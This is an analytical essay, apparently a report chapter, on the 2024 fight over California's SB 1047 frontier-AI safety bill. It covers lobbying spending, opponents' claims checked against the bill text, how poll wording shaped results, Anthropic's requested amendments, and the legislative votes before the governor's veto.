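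In the a16z podcast episode *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly member and post their objections online. The firm also set up a campaign website, and its partners wrote for newspapers and magazines. In early August, opponents published a burst of white papers, opinion articles and open letters, which Pirate Wires (2024) described with approval. Members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, also publicly opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited both in its letter a few days later.

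Another California bill from the same year shows how the industry worked inside the Capitol. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal wanted to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children, and his bill passed its early votes unanimously. The Senate Appropriations Committee then lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove, in amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal withdrew the bill. He told Pluribus News that opponents had targeted the appropriations stage, where they were confident of their relationships. His disappointment may have colored his account, but the amendments' resemblance to Meta's proposals supports it.

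### What the campaign cost

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying California's government in the third quarter of 2024, the most any organisation had reported for one quarter in a decade. Much of that money appears to have gone toward fighting bills other than SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that Google paid $7 million to a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Those two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and advertised against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism.

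Excluding the $9.75 million, Google spent about $1 million on all its lobbying that quarter, so its direct spending on SB 1047 was probably below $1 million. This estimate is inexact because the computer industry association also opposed SB 1047 and may have spent some of Google's money on it.

State filings don't show how much opponents spent on SB 1047 because, as with the supporters' spending, they give no figures for single bills. CalMatters (2025) reported that the filings also don't link individual lobbyists to particular bills or name the offices and staff they met. Some money appears twice, once when a company pays its trade association and again when the association spends it. The sum of all opponents' filings would therefore be a poor measure of what they spent against the bill.

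Opponents may well have outspent supporters on SB 1047, but the available figures do not show it. Opponents also had advantages that required little spending, such as a popular podcast, a list of founders and the fame of their companies. CalMatters estimated that corporate lobbying in California succeeded about 60% of the time, while two large unions got their way on nearly 70% of their bills. It judged success by what the legislature did and ignored vetoes, so its method would count SB 1047 as a defeat for the companies that opposed it.

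### Jail, open source and start-ups

Opponents relied heavily on three claims in their public campaign. Each claim needs to be checked against the bill's wording when it was made, because Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The main exchange was his 1 July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, and a16z's 14-page reply on 2 August (a16z, 2024).

Y Combinator's letter falsely warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill's June text did require a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it, whatever a user later did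 with the model.

In August a16z made a narrower argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct, but said that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about the size and likelihood of disasters. It argued that executives, fearing prosecution for omissions, would list every imaginable danger and make the certificates useless. This is a reasonable criticism of the perjury clause, but it is a much weaker claim than saying people would go to jail for other people's crimes.

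Midha had also claimed in June that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for the harms in the bill. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August a16z quoted that definition and complained that it was too vague.

The claim that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI had more basis at first. Until mid-June, the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies held by the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". That might have included a copy that a stranger had downloaded and was running in a rented data centre. An exception for models under non-negotiated licences was probably meant to protect open-source releases, but the Chamber of Commerce reasonably called it hard to interpret.

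On 18 June the Assembly privacy committee redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". In August a16z argued that the phrase about control applied only to derivatives, so the shutdown duty still covered every copy of the original model. That reading is grammatically correct, but the bill defined a derivative to include an unmodified copy, so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. Wiener's reading, that the duty did not cover such copies, was the better one, and the committee's analysis confirmed that this was intended. The amended text did not support Li's later claim that the "kill switch" would devastate open source.

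The third claim was that the bill would burden start-ups. Wiener replied that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train, so it did not apply to them. He was right about nearly all start-ups, but a16z found a gap. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would become responsible for the result, and the rule then had no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that amount of fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The final text added a $10 million minimum.

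The rest of a16z's argument on this point was weaker:

- It wrote that start-ups' training costs "routinely" exceeded $100 million, but its evidence was that some had raised more than that from investors. The threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model.
- It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The June text placed the duties on developers, and a person who made small modifications was not one.
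- It counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the threshold that applied to them was 10^26 operations, and none had reached it.

Wiener's letter was also partly inaccurate. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed, but the bill also allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety.

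### The case in good faith

Even *Lies and deception* acknowledged a reasonable case against the bill, and named Dean Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as critics who had argued in good faith. The Assembly privacy committee supported the bill, but its analysis contains the best evidence for that case. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

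Its analysts cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer. An outsider could therefore alter a model, and perhaps remove its safeguards, at trivial cost, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

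A company that keeps its weights private can manage this risk by inspecting customers' fine-tuning data, refusing suspicious requests and withdrawing a model that proves dangerous. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or its derivatives would enable a critical harm, so it was much harder to comply with for an open model. A cautious lawyer might advise Meta to stop publishing its largest models even if they were probably safe. Start-ups and universities would then lose free models, although the bill placed no duty on them. This argument is stronger than the one about the shutdown rule, and it doesn't depend on misreading the text.

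Supporters could reply that the difference in treatment was justified. If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning would turn a model into a useful guide to biological weapons, nobody should publish its weights, because they could not be taken back. The two sides disagree about how likely such a model is and how much good harmless models would do in the meantime. It also matters who would be harmed by a mistake, since wrongly withholding a safe model harms each of its users a little, while wrongly releasing a dangerous one may harm people who never used it.

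Ball and many other critics wanted the law to regulate harmful conduct instead of models. Midha compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in a car the driver had modified, and a16z noted that making biological weapons and attacking computer networks were already crimes. This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms, since the police can catch the offender and a court can compensate the victim, but less so for mass casualties. Prison may not deter someone willing to kill thousands of people, and no defendant could pay for the damage. Existing criminal law also gave developers little reason to find out beforehand what their models could do.

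Opponents such as a16z also pointed out that there were no agreed tests for whether a model was safe, so a company could not know in advance what would satisfy an auditor or a court. Wiener answered that the large developers had already promised to carry out safety tests. But breaking a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, whereas violating SB 1047 could have brought a penalty of tens of millions of dollars. It was reasonable for companies to want clearer standards before accepting that risk, and for Wiener to suspect that nobody would hurry to write them without a law.

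In July Wiener complained that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. When a16z replied in August, it asked him to reconsider the perjury clause but offered no replacement wording for any provision. Midha had already said there should be "zero liability at the model layer", which Wiener could not have accepted without giving up most of the bill.

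## What Californians thought of the bill

Both sides had polls to back their claim that most voters agreed with them. In seven surveys between May and September 2024, support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 78%. The margins of error were only about three to five points, so chance cannot explain a gap that wide. Most of it came from how the pollsters described the bill.

### Who ran the polls

Two of the bill's sponsors paid for polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which covered 800 likely voters from 18 to 22 May. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) was a YouGov survey of 1,136 registered voters nationwide, from 11 to 13 September.

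The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four more polls. The first, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), covered 1,000 Californians on 9 July. The second covered another 1,000 on 4 and 5 August, and the third followed later that month. For the fourth, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, worked out the wording with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill. They polled 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September and published the results in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

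The only unfavourable result came from the California Chamber of Commerce, a leading opponent of the bill. Its survey, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), polled 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August.

### How the wording moved the answer

| Poll | Dangers in the question | Objections in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | financial disruption, power cuts, biological weapons | none | 78% | 12% |
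| David Binder Research, May | the same | none | 77% | not given |
| AIPI with Ball, September | cyberattacks, biological weapons | concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |
| AIPI, July | cyberattacks, biological weapons | red tape, less innovation, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | none | fines on small start-ups, companies and jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |

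The sponsors' two polls used almost the same text. It said that companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release, add reasonable safeguards if the tests revealed a catastrophic danger, and answer to the attorney general if they failed to do so. The text fairly described the bill's main duty but left out the audits and any reason to object.

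Support was about the same among Californians in May and Americans in September, although opponents had campaigned loudly all summer. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the group's press release that most people still wanted regulation despite the industry's campaign to spread fear. It is at least as likely that most respondents had never seen the campaign and were reacting to the paragraph the pollsters gave them.

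YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, and 80% said yes, but respondents could not answer "not sure". When AIPI offered that option in July, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure.

In its own July poll question, AIPI told respondents that the bill would make companies test advanced AI for safety, and hold them liable for a catastrophe their model caused if they had not taken suitable precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides, but made the opponents sound shrill by having them accuse supporters of "fear mongering". Tech workers were slightly keener on the bill than other respondents, with 64% in support and 17% opposed, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. They were a small part of the sample, but the result suggests that a company's lobbyists do not necessarily speak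 for its staff.

Support in AIPI's polls rose to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The first rise is small enough to be due to chance. Opposition also grew, from 20% to 25%, so some undecided respondents may have made up their minds.

The Chamber's question described a different sort of bill, one with a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. It said that small start-ups might face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and it did not mention safety. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large number for a state of 39 million people.

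A Chamber spokeswoman, Denise Davis, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the language of the bill. She had a point about the size of the possible penalties and about the agency, since the bill at that time would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. But a small start-up could have incurred those penalties only by spending enormous sums on computing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed the range of developers covered among opponents' errors. Wiener said the Chamber had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

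The Chamber promoted its result in Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes and released the full wording only later. Olle noticed that the result was weak support for the Chamber's position, since fewer than half of the respondents opposed the bill even after reading only objections to it.

Support for the bill was 65% in AIPI's early August poll and 28% in the Chamber's, which began only four days after AIPI's ended. Californians had surely not changed their minds in between. People with settled views do not shift by 37 points when a pollster rewords the question, so many respondents must have formed their opinion while reading it.

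The same thing happened when pollsters asked which level of government should regulate AI. Rosenblatt offered a choice between federal and state policy, and federal won by 51% to 25%. He concluded that Californians did not want the state to set the rules. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47% said it should, against 34% who wanted only federal rules. The following year, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 73% of respondents nationwide wanted both levels to regulate AI, an option Rosenblatt had not offered.

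### Which result deserves the most weight

The poll by Colson and Ball is the best of the seven. Journalist Garrison Lovely acknowledged in The Guardian that groups sympathetic to the bill had produced the other favourable surveys, and that opponents dismissed them for that reason. This poll was harder to dismiss because Ball, one of the bill's most careful critics, had helped write the question. The question described the safety protocols, the audits, the compliance certificates, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) still supported the bill.

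However, the question used a rather abstract argument against the bill, that harming open-source AI would concentrate power in the industry. It left out the warning that companies and jobs would leave California, which may have been the opponents' best argument with ordinary voters. AIPI's July question included the possibility that companies might leave, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one, so adding the warning would probably have narrowed the lead without reversing it.

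Colson and Ball also tested how well support held up. When they gave respondents fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the supporters' lead shrank to 48% against 33%. Only half of Democrats now sided with the supporters, perhaps because they had learned that Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Voters would have heard those names often in a real statewide campaign, so the result with names may better predict how a referendum would have gone. In both tests, more Californians favoured the bill than opposed it once they knew roughly what was in it.

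It is unclear how many Californians knew anything about the bill before they were polled. AIPI did not ask in its July questionnaire whether people had heard of SB 1047, and the pollsters' summaries of the other surveys include no figure. The closest evidence is from Rosenblatt's poll, in which 87% of respondents said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI in general, rather than about the bill.

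### Why a popular bill can be safe to ignore

A preference is the opinion people give when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them without prompting, and in particular whether it changes their vote or leads them to call their legislator. A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to worry mainly about salience.

Voting against a popular bill can be safer for a legislator, even before counting campaign donations. In a hypothetical district, 62% of voters support a bill and 25% oppose it. If one in 200 supporters would abandon a legislator who voted no, and one in 50 opponents would abandon a legislator who voted yes, then voting no would lose the legislator 0.31% of the electorate and voting yes would lose 0.5%.

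People can strongly support a bill in a poll without considering the issue a priority. In the YouGov survey, 54% of respondents "strongly" supported the bill, but choosing that answer took no effort. David Binder Research found that 61% of likely voters considered AI safety rules a very important priority for California, but it asked about AI by itself, and almost any danger sounds important when voters don't have to compare it with others. When the California Endowment (2025), a health foundation, reported how voters ranked individual issues, homelessness, housing costs and the cost of living ranked highest.

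In AIPI's July survey, 38% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for their state representative if that person supported SB 1047, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. This suggested that supporting the bill could win votes, but Democrats responded most favorably, and many of them would have voted for a Democratic legislator anyway. Among independents, whose votes are easier to win or lose, 56% said it would make no difference. The survey probably exaggerates the effect, because the question had just reminded people of an issue they might not have thought about when voting.

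AIPI described AI at the time as "less salient as a political issue than other topics", even though it had good reason to present AI as a major one. It explained that the technology had so far had only moderate effects.

Evidence of what people did about the bill is scarcer. The post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces a statement the sponsors made after the veto, which said that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition. The statement also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill. Four thousand callers is about one for every 10,000 Californians, and most of this supposed coalition neither called nor signed, as Olson would have expected.

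Wiener himself went against majority opinion when amending the bill. In early August AIPI polled voters on several changes that Anthropic wanted. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that voters preferred to keep the Frontier Model Division by 56% to 16%, and that 51% thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety protocols. Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate". Ten days later Wiener removed the division, and the final text allowed redactions. He had little reason to fear for his seat, since probably few of his constituents had a view on the division before pollsters described it.

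Even when voters don't consider an issue a priority, their support makes a bill easier to vote for and makes it awkward to openly oppose any regulation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told KQED in August 2024 that the industry understood that neither the public nor lawmakers would accept "another go-round of no regulation". But politicians could respond to this pressure by supporting an AI bill other than SB 1047.

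Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary that favoured the bill, argued that the veto might be a grave miscalculation because voters had said they would hold Newsom responsible. That would hurt him only if they remembered the veto at a later election and cared more about it than about everything else he had done.

### Polling since the veto

Later polls suggest that the preference for regulation did not come from the fight over SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, surveyed 1,601 Californian adults through YouGov in June and July 2025. Respondents wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Democrats and Republicans differed only slightly.

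Massachusetts voters generally supported all nine AI safety rules in a poll published in July 2026, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). The rules would make companies report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protect employees who raise concerns, and impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought that people felt disoriented and powerless as the technology sped up, and that they wanted their elected representatives to act.

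It is harder to tell whether AI now affects how people vote. The best Californian evidence from 2026 comes from the 23rd congressional district, whose Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, wanted federal law to override state AI rules. In a survey for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, 56% of his constituents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who did this.

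That is a sizeable share, especially in a Republican district. But "weaken" is a loaded word, as "bureaucrats" was in the Chamber's poll, and Obernolte would have talked about a single national standard. The question also has the same flaw as AIPI's in 2024, since it covered only one issue. The two surveys don't show a trend, because AIPI asked Californians about rewarding a legislator for a law they did not yet have, while the 2026 question was about punishing one for taking protections away, and people may well feel more strongly about a loss.

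## The amendments of 2024 and the votes in the legislature

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, five times in each house, before sending it to Newsom, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Most of the amendments made the bill more lenient or stricter for some group, so they show who could win concessions from Wiener and the committee chairs. The biggest changes came in June, when the Assembly privacy committee rewrote much of the text, and in mid-August, when Wiener amended the bill as it came off the suspense file.

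Ten provisions changed as follows. The spring column gives the text up to 5 June, just before the committee's rewrite.

| Provision | Spring | June and July | Final text | Who asked | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | none in April, $100 million by 5 June | $100 million | $100 million | open-source developers, start-ups | developers of cheaper models |
| Fine-tuned models | by 5 June, new developer responsible after using 25% of the original computing power | after 3 × 10^25 operations | the same, plus a $10 million minimum | privacy committee, then Anthropic | start-ups, open-source developers |
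| Shutdown | copies held by the developer or a data-centre operator, with an exception for some licences | only copies the developer controls | the same | Chamber of Commerce, open-source developers | companies that publish weights |
| Perjury | applied to compliance certificates | the same | no perjury penalty | Anthropic, a16z, Y Combinator | executives of large developers |
| Safety standard | reasonable assurance | the same | reasonable care | Anthropic, a16z | large developers |
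| Frontier Model Division | new office in the Department of Technology | in the Government Operations Agency, with a board of five and more powers | no division; the agency has three of its duties, under a board of nine | Anthropic | large developers |
| Penalties before harm | for any violation | the same | only for an imminent threat | Anthropic | large developers |
| Outside audits | optional | compulsory from 2028 | compulsory every year from 2026 | privacy committee | the public, audit firms |
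| Whistleblowers | employees could report violations to the attorney general | by July, a role for the Labor Commissioner and duties for contractors | protection for reporting dangers that break no rule; lighter duties for contractors | privacy committee, AI company staff; Anthropic on contractors | employees, contractors |
| Prices | uniform price lists for large models and cloud computing | the same | no such rule | Anthropic, start-ups, large companies | cloud companies, large developers |

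### The June rewrite

The Assembly privacy committee made the bill clearer and, in several places, stricter. The earlier version allowed a developer to claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a model would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a company had to certify this before it had trained the model and could test it. The committee agreed that this was confusing. It abolished the exemption, probably not the remedy the Chamber wanted, and so required every developer of a covered model to write a safety plan and assess the risks.

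The committee also closed some loopholes. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the committee's staff worried that this might only mean trying not to release it. The amended bill prohibited release. The earlier version had also exempted "derivative" models without saying that someone else had to own them, so a company could have escaped most of its duties by copying its own model onto other machines and running the copy.

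The original definition of critical harm had a gap because it excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. A stabbing spree by a robot might not have counted, for example, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. The committee replaced this exception with a narrower one for information that the public could already get. In August Wiener narrowed it again, to information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. The exception would therefore not cover a weapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers, even though the papers were public.

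The compulsory audits were the largest new burden. An earlier version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text moved the audits up to 2026 but did not make release depend on a certificate or require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The first audits would have been due a year before the state's deadline for writing the rules for auditors.

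Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, and her staff were responsible for much of what the safety side gained in June. All eight Democrats on the committee voted for the bill, and its three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Wiener also promised to keep working on enforcement and whistleblower protections with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed the bill nine to one on 2 July.

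### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic was unusual among the companies SB 1047 was likely to cover in offering detailed terms for its support. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied it to Wiener. The company opposed the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators adopted all of its proposed amendments. If they adopted only some, the company said it "may or may not" support the bill.

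Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning lawsuits against a company whose precautions fell short of the state's standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might lock companies into poor ones. Its own leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

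Anthropic wanted the law to make each large developer publish a safety plan but leave the contents to the company. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Companies would then have a financial reason to write good plans. Anthropic added that this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in but would share the liability if they were wrong.

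Relying on liability is a sensible way to regulate a young industry, but it works least well for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that in court, whether its model does $20 billion of damage or $500 billion. A lawsuit also requires surviving victims or heirs. Anthropic's proposal therefore relied on companies being more careful than their financial exposure alone would make them.

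Wiener met two of Anthropic's six main requests in full, two in part and two not at all:

- He removed the rules on uniform pricing, and he made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care.
- He abolished the Frontier Model Division but passed its most important powers to an existing agency. He restricted penalties before harm but left the attorney general able to seek court orders.
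- He kept the identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. He also refused to limit whistleblower protections to reports that a company had lied about its safety plan or broken it.

Anthropic's smaller requests had similarly mixed results. The amended bill dropped the perjury penalty and no longer required developers to specify their tests before training began. But it still required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days. Anthropic also wanted responsibility for a fine-tuned model to pass to the new developer once fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener accepted the $10 million but not the percentage, so for a model that had cost $500 million, the threshold was $10 million instead of $50 million.

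The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was smaller than it sounds. It moved the standard from the result, where a developer's plan had to give good grounds for thinking the model was not unreasonably dangerous, to the developer's conduct. As the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in the spring, California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The amendment therefore brought the bill closer to a duty developers already had, although SB 1047 would still have required them to write down how they planned to fulfil it.

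On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, and it expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years. It still worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, under rules the state had yet to write. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

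### A developer that ignores its own safety plan

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. It promises in its safety plan that outside biologists will check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The company falls behind a competitor, skips the check and releases the model. Three months later an employee reports this to the attorney general, though nobody has been hurt.

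Under the July text, the attorney general could have sued for a penalty of about $20 million, or about $60 million for a later violation. The state would only have had to prove that the company broke the law, which is why Anthropic objected. An order to shut down the model would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The final text allowed no penalty in this case unless the attorney general could show an imminent threat, which would have been hard because the company had skipped the test most likely to reveal one. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to run the test. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury, a standard he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason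 to make the remaining powers sound adequate. But Anthropic, which wanted those powers narrowed, also thought they were broad.

An auditor might also expose the company in a published report, and if the company had told the state it was complying with the law, it might have broken existing rules on filing false documents. But the most likely result of skipping the check would be a court order to do it late. The July penalty was a stronger deterrent, though $20 million might not have stopped a company that expected to make billions by releasing first.

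Anthropic had not asked for the penalty to be removed in a case like this one. In its July letter, it proposed keeping enforcement before harm for companies that failed to "develop, publish, or implement" a safety plan, and the company in the example failed to implement one. Wiener therefore gave large developers more than Anthropic had requested on penalties but less on court orders, because the attorney general could seek a court order to enforce any part of the bill.

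### Whether one company got more than the public coalition

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Supporters who wanted a tougher bill got less of what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute did not get the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks removed, and most voters in AIPI's poll had wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division.

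One of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action, also lost part of what it had joined the campaign for when the pricing rules were removed. The rules were the bill's main tool against the large cloud companies the group wanted to restrain. Calvin wrote that start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences. The group did keep CalCompute, which Wiener moved to the University of California. The pricing rules were probably the easiest provision for Wiener to give up because they were the least connected to catastrophic risk, and the sponsor that lost them was the one that cared least about such risks.

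Even so, a count of amendments exaggerates Anthropic's power. The sponsors had helped shape the bill from the beginning, so it already contained much of what they wanted, and the count leaves out provisions that survived. These included the safety plans, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the duty to report incidents. Anthropic opposed the text before it was amended, and got about half of the changes it asked for.

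Anthropic had influence partly because it would have to obey the law. When opponents said that compliance was impractical, Anthropic could answer from experience, because it had already used its own safety policy for two major product launches. The four thousand people who called the governor's office could not offer that evidence. Anthropic also gave Wiener specific changes to the bill's wording, whereas a16z and Y Combinator had given him no detailed proposal to negotiate over.

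Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He said they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. Wald was right that the main problem for open models remained, since a developer could still be responsible for what others did with weights it could not take back. But he understated the changes. A university laboratory that fine-tuned a covered model would now count as its developer only if it spent at least $10 million on computing. The original developer would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", which excluded harm an attacker could have done just as well without it.

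### Whether the concessions reduced opposition

Apart from Anthropic, the bill's prominent critics mostly kept their positions. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had already called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and the company declined to discuss the amendments. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, the day the committee approved the changes. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

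OpenAI's letter opposing the bill came on 21 August. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work, an objection that no amendment to the bill's details could meet.

These critics may have sincerely opposed any state law of this kind. They may also have had a tactical reason to keep opposing the bill. A company gains nothing by withdrawing its public opposition while a bill's author is still making concessions, since further pressure may win more. Wiener could not make his August concessions conditional on an opponent's silence, and once they were in the text, every developer benefited from them.

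### How legislators voted

In six committee and floor votes from April to July, legislators cast 74 votes for SB 1047 and two against. Opposition grew after Wiener softened the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the weaker version by 11 to 3, the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

The votes do not show that the amendments lost the bill support, because many Republicans had avoided voting in the spring. Neither Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee voted on 16 May, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The three Republicans who had missed the Assembly privacy committee's vote in June all voted no on the floor in August, after the industry's campaign had made the bill hard to ignore.

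Published counts of the Assembly vote differ, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), gives 48 to 16 on 28 August. The journal lists members by name without their parties. Matching the names to parties, and adding the 15 members who did not vote, produces this split:

| | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

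One of the 80 seats was vacant. The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had supported the bill in committee in June, voted against it in August even though amendments had softened it.

Of the 15 members who did not vote on SB 1047, 13 voted on the next bill in the journal, so most of them were there that day. (One, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding when SB 1047 came up.) Abstaining hurts a bill as much as voting no, because the bill needs 41 yes votes however many members abstain. It also lets a member avoid openly opposing either a popular safety bill or the technology industry.

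The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9, with one senator not voting. The bill had lost only two yes votes there since May, but noes had risen by eight. The 30 votes were three more than the Senate would need to override a veto. The Assembly vote was six short of the number needed there, and yes votes from six of the nine Democrats who had not voted would have been enough.

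No public record shows how many votes, if any, the concessions won. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of them might make the bill more likely to pass. The bill passed the Assembly with seven votes to spare, so the amendments changed the outcome there only if at least eight members would otherwise have withheld their support.

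They probably mattered more in the Appropriations Committee, where Wicks could have stopped the bill without asking those members to vote. She released it on the day Wiener amended it, and later said many legislators wanted some guardrails without stifling innovation and economic growth.

### The AI discrimination bill shelved the same week

Bauer-Kahan had less success with her own bill, AB 2930, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It also faced heavy lobbying. After the Senate drastically scaled it back, she withdrew it in the last hours of the session and planned to reintroduce it the next year, Pluribus News reported.

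AB 2930 would have affected many more firms than SB 1047, because a discrimination law covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Most of these firms had less to lose than Google or Meta had from SB 1047, so a simple version of Olson's theory would have given AB 2930 the better chance. But firms in many industries already belong to trade associations with lobbyists in Sacramento, which makes them much easier to organise. A bill that affects employers everywhere also gives more legislators a local business to worry about.

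Wiener gave up penalties, a regulator and a sponsor's pricing rules because he thought the remaining bill was worth passing, whereas Bauer-Kahan decided that what remained of hers was not. Wiener may also have had more bargaining power, since he chaired the Senate Budget Committee and few legislators want to offend someone who helps decide what the state will fund. On 9 September the legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom, who had three weeks to decide.

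## The governor's veto

To defeat SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, opponents would have had to turn at least eight of the 48 members who voted for it. Once the bill reached Newsom, they had to persuade only him. Wiener could no longer offer amendments, which had been supporters' best means of persuasion, because the legislature was in recess and a California governor cannot change a bill's wording.

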